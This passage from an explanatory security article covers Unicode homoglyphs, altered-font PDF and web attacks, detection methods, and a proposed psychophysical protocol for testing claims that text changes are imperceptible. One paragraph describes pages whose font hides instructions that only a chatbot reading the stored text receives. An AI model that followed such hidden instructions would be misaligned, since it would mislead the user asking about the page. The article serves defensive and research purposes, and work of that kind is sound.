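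Other software catches different changes. Compatibility normalization (NFKC) converts styled versions of a character into the ordinary one. In the study, it removed 96% of the pairs of styled and ordinary characters but left 93% of the homoglyph pairs from different scripts. The table shows how each observer could treat the same English word.

| Change | Reader | Mixed-script check | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
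| Cyrillic а in place of a | Usually sees nothing odd | Flags the word | Leaves it |
| Full-width ａ in place of a | Sees a wider letter | Accepts the word | Restores the a |
| Zero-width space inserted | Usually sees nothing odd | Accepts the word | Leaves it |
| Ordinary misspelling | Can see it | Accepts the word | Leaves it |

Unicode also marks some characters as restricted, meaning that it advises against using them in names such as web addresses. Nemecek and colleagues found that avoiding the mixed-script check makes a watermark rely more on these restricted characters, so trying to pass one filter can make the text more likely to be flagged by another.

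The check is also less suitable for some languages than for English. In Tamil, it flagged 80.1% of words even when the researchers avoided substitutes from other scripts. The main cause was a very common Tamil sign with a lookalike that many scripts share. Unicode's data don't list Tamil among those scripts, so any word containing the lookalike counts as mixing scripts.

Le and colleagues found a similar contrast in attacks on classifiers of toxic and hateful text. Without any cleaning, DeepWordBug succeeded 38% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the data. After software replaced accented letters and homoglyphs with plain ones, DeepWordBug succeeded only 1% to 6% of the time. The spellings collected from real people still succeeded 73% to 97% of the time. A reader could easily see those changes, but they included no accented letters or homoglyphs for the software to replace.

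### Authors who supply the font

So far, the attacker has had to find characters that look alike in somebody else's font. But an attacker who creates a PDF or web page can often supply the font as well, and can alter its table of glyphs to make a character appear as any shape. For example, a stored q could appear as an a. Measurements of ordinary fonts don't apply in this case, because the attacker can make two unrelated characters look identical.

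In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) made PDF files that showed people one text and gave software another. They demonstrated the attack against systems that assign papers to conference reviewers, plagiarism checkers and search engines. For example, a document could turn up in searches unrelated to its visible contents. These services usually extracted the stored text instead of running OCR on the pages, which would have taken more computing time.

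PDFs suit the attack because people trust how they look. Markwood and colleagues point out that PDF is the standard format for making a document look the same on every computer, and that people can't easily edit it with common programs. Readers therefore tend to assume that the file is sound, even though its stored characters may differ from the ones displayed.

The same mismatch can arise on a web page that supplies its own font. A visitor sees the shapes that the page's author chose, while a chatbot that reads the stored text may receive different words, possibly including instructions. If the visitor asks the chatbot about the page, its answer may be based on text the visitor doesn't see.

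This kind of deception works only if the text stays with its font. If a user copies a passage into a chatbot's text box, the box displays the stored characters in its own font, and the user may see nonsense. If the user uploads the whole PDF instead, the font stays with the text. An attacker posting on a social network normally can't use this method, because they have to use the platform's fonts.

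In *Content masking attacks against information-based services*, Liu, Lu and colleagues describe a way to detect it. A program takes a character's code from the file, draws the character in the embedded font, reads the image with OCR and compares the result with the code. A mismatch suggests that the font is deceptive. The program would have to allow for ordinary homoglyphs, since OCR could read a Cyrillic а in a genuine Russian document as a Latin a. Readers can do a rougher check by pasting a passage into a plain text editor, where words that depended on the altered font will look different.

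## How should a claim of imperceptibility be stated and tested?

Unless the author supplies the font, as in a PDF, the reader's software determines how an altered text looks. A claim that a change is imperceptible should therefore specify both the software and the reader. The 2021 definition specifies neither. The definition and test protocol below are proposals, not established standards. Like the 2021 definition, they treat a change as imperceptible if the picture is identical or readers overlook the difference. The methods for testing readers come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people perceive physical differences.

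### A definition in steps

Let s be the original text, s′ the altered text, and R(e, s) the image that rendering environment e produces from s. If R(e, s′) = R(e, s), the change is invisible in e and doesn't need to be tested on readers.

If the pictures differ, the definition has to include an observer. Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein's *Psychophysical Methods* explains that people don't have a sharp threshold below which every difference is invisible. Someone who sees the same faint stimulus many times detects it on some trials and misses it on others, and the detection rate rises gradually with the strength of the stimulus. By convention, the threshold is the strength that people detect half the time, so they can sometimes detect weaker stimuli too. In the paper's example, the threshold is 4.29 on an arbitrary scale, but the observer detected a stimulus of strength 3 on 24% of trials.

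A change just below the conventional threshold could therefore reveal an attack to almost half of readers. A detection rate is more useful than this threshold. Let D(e, s, s′) be the share of readers in environment e who detect the change from s to s′ during a stated task, minus the share who would report a change in the unaltered text. The change is hidden in e if D is at most a stated limit, t.

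The right limit depends on the attack. An attacker who sends one forged invoice might accept a 5% risk of being noticed, but one who posts the same text to a thousand people should expect about ten to notice even if D is only 1%, and one of them may warn the rest.

With D and t fixed, a claim of imperceptibility can take three forms.

| Claim | Condition | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden in some environment | D ≤ t in at least one environment | A test in one named environment |
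| Hidden in every environment of a named set | D ≤ t in each member of the set | A test in each member |
| Hidden in a stated share of environments, weighted by use | The environments where D ≤ t make up at least that share of use | Tests in each environment, and figures for how much the intended readers use it |

Much of the published evidence supports only the weakest claim, that a perturbation is hidden in some environment. For example, Boucher and colleagues reported that their reordering method worked in Chromium. Boucher and Anderson's survey of code editors disproves the claim that the attack is hidden in every environment in a named set, because the deceptive code looked as intended in only 12 of 25 combinations. The survey doesn't show that the attack would fool 48% of programmers, because it counts popular and rarely used editors equally. Unicode's intentional list doesn't establish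 any of the three claims by itself, because it doesn't describe any particular font.

Li and colleagues limited their claim more carefully by not saying that their 130 characters are invisible in all contexts. They missed the condition for a named set only because they did not identify the programs in their test.

Nobody can confirm a claim that a change is hidden in every possible environment, because someone can always install another font, but one counterexample refutes it.

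For the weighted claim, suppose that half of the intended readers use Chrome on Android, 30% use Safari on Apple devices and 20% use Edge on Windows. A change that is hidden in Chrome and Safari but not in Edge is hidden in 80% of use. If 40% of the Edge users notice it and nobody else does, then 8% of all readers notice it. Both figures are correct, so a claim should specify whether its percentage refers to environments or readers. The shares must also describe the people the attacker wants to reach, so the popularity of Android phones is irrelevant if everyone in the targeted company uses Edge.

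### What an attacker and a defender need to know

Suppose two letters look the same in Arial but not in Georgia. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's font and can't risk being noticed has to avoid this pair. But if the defender doesn't know the font either, they have to guard against the pair, because some readers will see the text in Arial.

Let A be the set of pairs that work in Arial and G the set that work in Georgia. The attacker needs the pairs that work in both fonts, which is the intersection A ∩ G, while the defender needs the pairs that work in at least one, which is the union A ∪ G. Adding more fonts to the comparison can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union.

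Whisper Security's *Whisper visual-confusables* (2026), the dataset of lookalikes in three browsers, illustrates the difference. An attacker who must succeed in all three browsers can use only 400 of its 2,402 pairs, or 16.7%. A defender who has to protect users of all three must also block the other 2,002, because each could deceive the users of at least one browser. These counts include pairs that would pass only at a quick glance, so an attacker who needs nearly identical letters in every browser has at most 400 pairs, and probably fewer.

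The intersection is the right set only for an attacker who can't risk failing. A spammer who only needs to deceive most recipients can instead choose pairs by their weighted share of use. A defender may also not want to block everything in the union, because a longer list will flag more legitimate text.

For software that checks names and messages for lookalikes, paultendo recommends a similar rule. If an app always uses Arial, it needs to check only the 239 pairs that score as high-risk in that font. If it uses several fonts, it should use each pair's highest score across those fonts. For email, where the font is unpredictable, it should use the full list of 1,397 pairs. Some pairs are missing from a font's list because nobody has scored them in that font, so a missing pair isn't necessarily safe.

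An attacker who makes several changes needs them all to be hidden in the same environment. If one swap is hidden only in Chrome and another only in Safari, a sentence that contains both will have a visible change in each browser.

### How small risks add up

Even in one environment, the number of changes matters. The earlier formula for changes that are equally easy to notice extends to independent changes with different probabilities, p₁, p₂ and so on. The chance of noticing at least one of n changes is:

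P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Vision researchers call this probability summation. With the invented 2% chance per change used earlier, the chance that a reader notices at least one change is 9.6% for five changes and 63.6% for fifty. An attacker who wants to keep that total at 5% can accept a risk of about 1% per change with five changes, but only 0.1% with fifty.

Independence is often a poor assumption because all the changes in a message are displayed in the same font. Suppose that 90% of readers have a font in which the altered letters look identical to the originals, and 10% have a font in which they notice each altered letter with a probability of 20%. The average chance of noticing a change is still 2%, but only 10% of readers notice anything in a message with fifty changes, and 6.7% in a message with five.

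Clustered changes can also stand out more than the formula implies. If we don't assume that each change is noticed independently, the chance that a reader notices at least one lies between the largest individual chance and the sum of them all. For fifty changes at 2% each, that range is 2% to 100%.

Experiments with photographs are another reason not to simply add differences together. In *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes* (2008), To, Lovell and colleagues asked people to rate how different two pictures looked after one or two features, such as an object's colour or position, had changed. The ratings for two changes were lower than the sum of the ratings for each change alone. Under the formula that fitted best, two changes rated 20 each would together get about 26, not 40. These differences were mostly easy to see, and the participants rated their size, so the formula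 doesn't predict how likely a reader is to notice an altered letter. Researchers have also debated whether probability summation explains how people detect combined stimuli, as To and colleagues note.

A researcher should test the whole text, with as many changes as the attack will use, rather than extrapolate from a result for a single letter.

### A test protocol

The following procedure would test the claims defined above.

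1. **Name the environments.** Record the font and its version, the size and style, the program, the operating system, and the fonts available for fallback.
2. **Draw complete sentences.** Put the original and the altered text where a reader would find them, such as an email or a comment, and try more than one column width.
3. **Check the set-up.** Draw the original twice and confirm that the pictures match. Confirm too that the program still has the altered characters and hasn't removed them.
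4. **Compare the pixels.** If the original and altered pictures are identical, stop there for that environment.
5. **Test for spontaneous noticing.** Give readers an ordinary task without telling them that the text may be altered.
6. **Test for discrimination.** Ask readers to tell the altered picture from the original.
7. **Report each environment separately.** Publish the texts, the pictures and the number of readers along with the result.

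Nemecek and colleagues set a good example of how to name fonts. They identify the Noto and DejaVu fonts they used by release and by file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, so other researchers can check that they have the same font files.

Their results also show why it matters to test whole sentences. In a typical reader's fonts, substitutes that passed their test for invisibility accounted for 16% of the information that substitutions could carry in English. Most of this came from replacements for the ordinary space. Because blank characters have no ink, the researchers compared them by width, and the test counted a carriage return as identical to a space. Anyone who opened the whole sentence in a text editor would probably see the line break immediately.

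Readers should see the text at its original size. If a website enlarges or shrinks a screenshot to fit the window, the scaling may blur away a one-pixel difference or exaggerate it. Hexley, Morimoto and Spitschan (2023), in *Psychophysics*, warn that researchers can't calibrate size, brightness or colour in online experiments as they can in a laboratory. One remedy they mention is having participants match an on-screen object to a credit card, which reveals the display's true size.

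### Why two reader tests are needed

To test whether people notice a perturbation spontaneously, a researcher could ask them to read an email and decide how to reply, then ask whether anything about the text seemed unusual and, if so, where. Each person can take this test only once, because the second question prompts them to look for changes. Some participants should get the unaltered email, to show how often people report a change that isn't there.

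Their answers are informative, but a "no" doesn't prove they saw nothing. In the first experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line unexpectedly appeared to one side, and 28.6% of participants said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Almost two-thirds of those who had denied noticing it chose the correct side, compared with the half expected from guessing.

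Nartker and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate how well people could see the line from how willing they were to report it. In their fifth experiment, 71% of participants who had been shown an unexpected object said they had noticed something, as did 7.2% of those who had been shown nothing. If H is the first rate, F the second, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, then:

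d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′, which measures sensitivity, is about 2.0, and c, which measures bias, is 0.45. A d′ of zero would mean that people said "yes" equally often with and without the object. A positive c means that people are reluctant to say "yes".

A forced choice reduces the effect of this reluctance. The researcher could show the original picture, then an identical copy and an altered version in either order, and ask which of the two differs from the original. The altered version should come first in half of the trials, and participants must guess if they see no difference. If they see the difference in a share q of trials and guess in the rest, they will be right in ½ + q/2 of all trials. A score of 55% would then mean that they saw the difference in 10% of trials.

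The two tests support different claims. The spontaneous answer matters more for an email the reader has never seen, because a reader who half-notices a heavy letter but isn't sure enough to mention it will probably act on the message anyway. A reviewer who can compare the text with an earlier version is closer to making a forced choice. Someone who calls two texts indistinguishable should test that claim with experienced observers because, as Hexley and colleagues explain, performance usually improves with practice before it reaches its limit. A test of unprompted noticing should use naive readers, who don't know the purpose of the experiment.

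### How many readers?

If none of ten readers notices a change, that is only weak evidence that the change is imperceptible. If each reader has a chance p of noticing it, the chance that n independent readers all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on p, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* uses the same formula for medical trials in which no patient has had a particular adverse event.

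For larger groups, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication, provided that n is above 30.

| Readers, none of whom noticed | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
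|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With ten readers, the true detection rate could still be one in four. Another reason to test whole texts is that it takes far fewer readers, as the last row shows. An attacker who makes fifty changes and accepts a total detection risk of 5% can accept a risk of only about 0.1% per change. Testing one letter at a time against that limit would take around 3,000 readers, while testing the complete text against the 5% limit takes about 60.

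Here n is the number of readers. Ten people who each read thirty altered sentences count as 10 readers, not 300, because they differ in eyesight and attention and will soon guess what the experiment is about. The result applies only to the texts and environments tested. If 100 people read the message in each of three browsers and nobody notices, the limit is 3% for each browser, not 1%.

If no readers report a perturbation, that result is meaningful only if the test could have recorded one they noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no adverse events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. In a reading test, researchers could show a small extra group a text with an obvious fault, such as a missing-glyph box. If most of that group reports nothing, the question is not a reliable way to find out what readers notice.

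The rule of 3/n applies only when no reader reports a change. Suppose 7% of 300 people who saw the altered text say something was unusual, and so do 7% of 300 who saw the original. The best estimate of the difference is zero, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Asking readers to point to the change would remove most of the false reports and make the result more precise.

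Discrimination tests need more answers, but each reader can give many. If readers are purely guessing, a researcher needs about 620 independent choices for an 80% chance of showing, with the usual 95% confidence, that their true score is below 55%. Several people should split these choices, because answers from the same person are not fully independent.

A properly limited claim, with invented results, might read: "In Chrome with Arial at 16 pixels, the original and altered emails produced identical pictures. In Edge with Segoe UI at the same size, the pictures differed, but none of 300 readers reported the change, so we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such readers would report it." The full report would add the version numbers and the date.

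### Is it worth the trouble?

Testing every attack on hundreds of people in dozens of fonts would be expensive. Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein acknowledge that the most reliable way to measure a threshold is time-consuming. It uses five to nine stimulus strengths, each shown at least 20 times, so each observer gives at least 100 to 180 answers. But a test of spontaneous noticing needs a new person for every answer. Testing five environments, each with 300 people reading the altered text and 300 reading the original, would take 3,000 people.

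Researchers can avoid most of this work. A program can compare the pixels in many environments without readers, and environments where the pictures match need no further testing. Researchers who can't test the rest can still report the pixel results and leave out the claim about readers. Large online studies are also feasible, since Nartker and colleagues tested 25,000 people, each on a single critical trial.

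The objection that results soon go out of date is harder to answer. A browser update can change how a control character looks, and paultendo warns that a different version of an operating system may use a different fallback font. Unicode's data also change. The Python library that Nemecek and colleagues used for normalization was based on Unicode 14, but their character lists came from Unicode 17, so 158 of the 8,275 characters in their study were too new for the library.

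An old result remains true of the font and program versions it names, but it becomes weaker evidence of what people see today. Researchers can publish the code that renders and compares the texts so that others can repeat the pixel test after an update. They would need to test new readers only where the images had changed in a way that might matter.

Some researchers prefer a single reference font such as GNU Unifont because anybody can download it and reproduce the result. This is a good reason to include one, especially when comparing several attacks under the same conditions. But success in Unifont shows only that a change is hidden in one rarely used environment. Adding free fonts such as Noto, identified by version, would make the test more realistic without making it harder to repeat. Tests with system fonts are harder to repeat. Nemecek and colleagues recorded the hashes of the three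 they used but couldn't redistribute the files, so anyone repeating that part of the study has to find a computer with the same versions installed.
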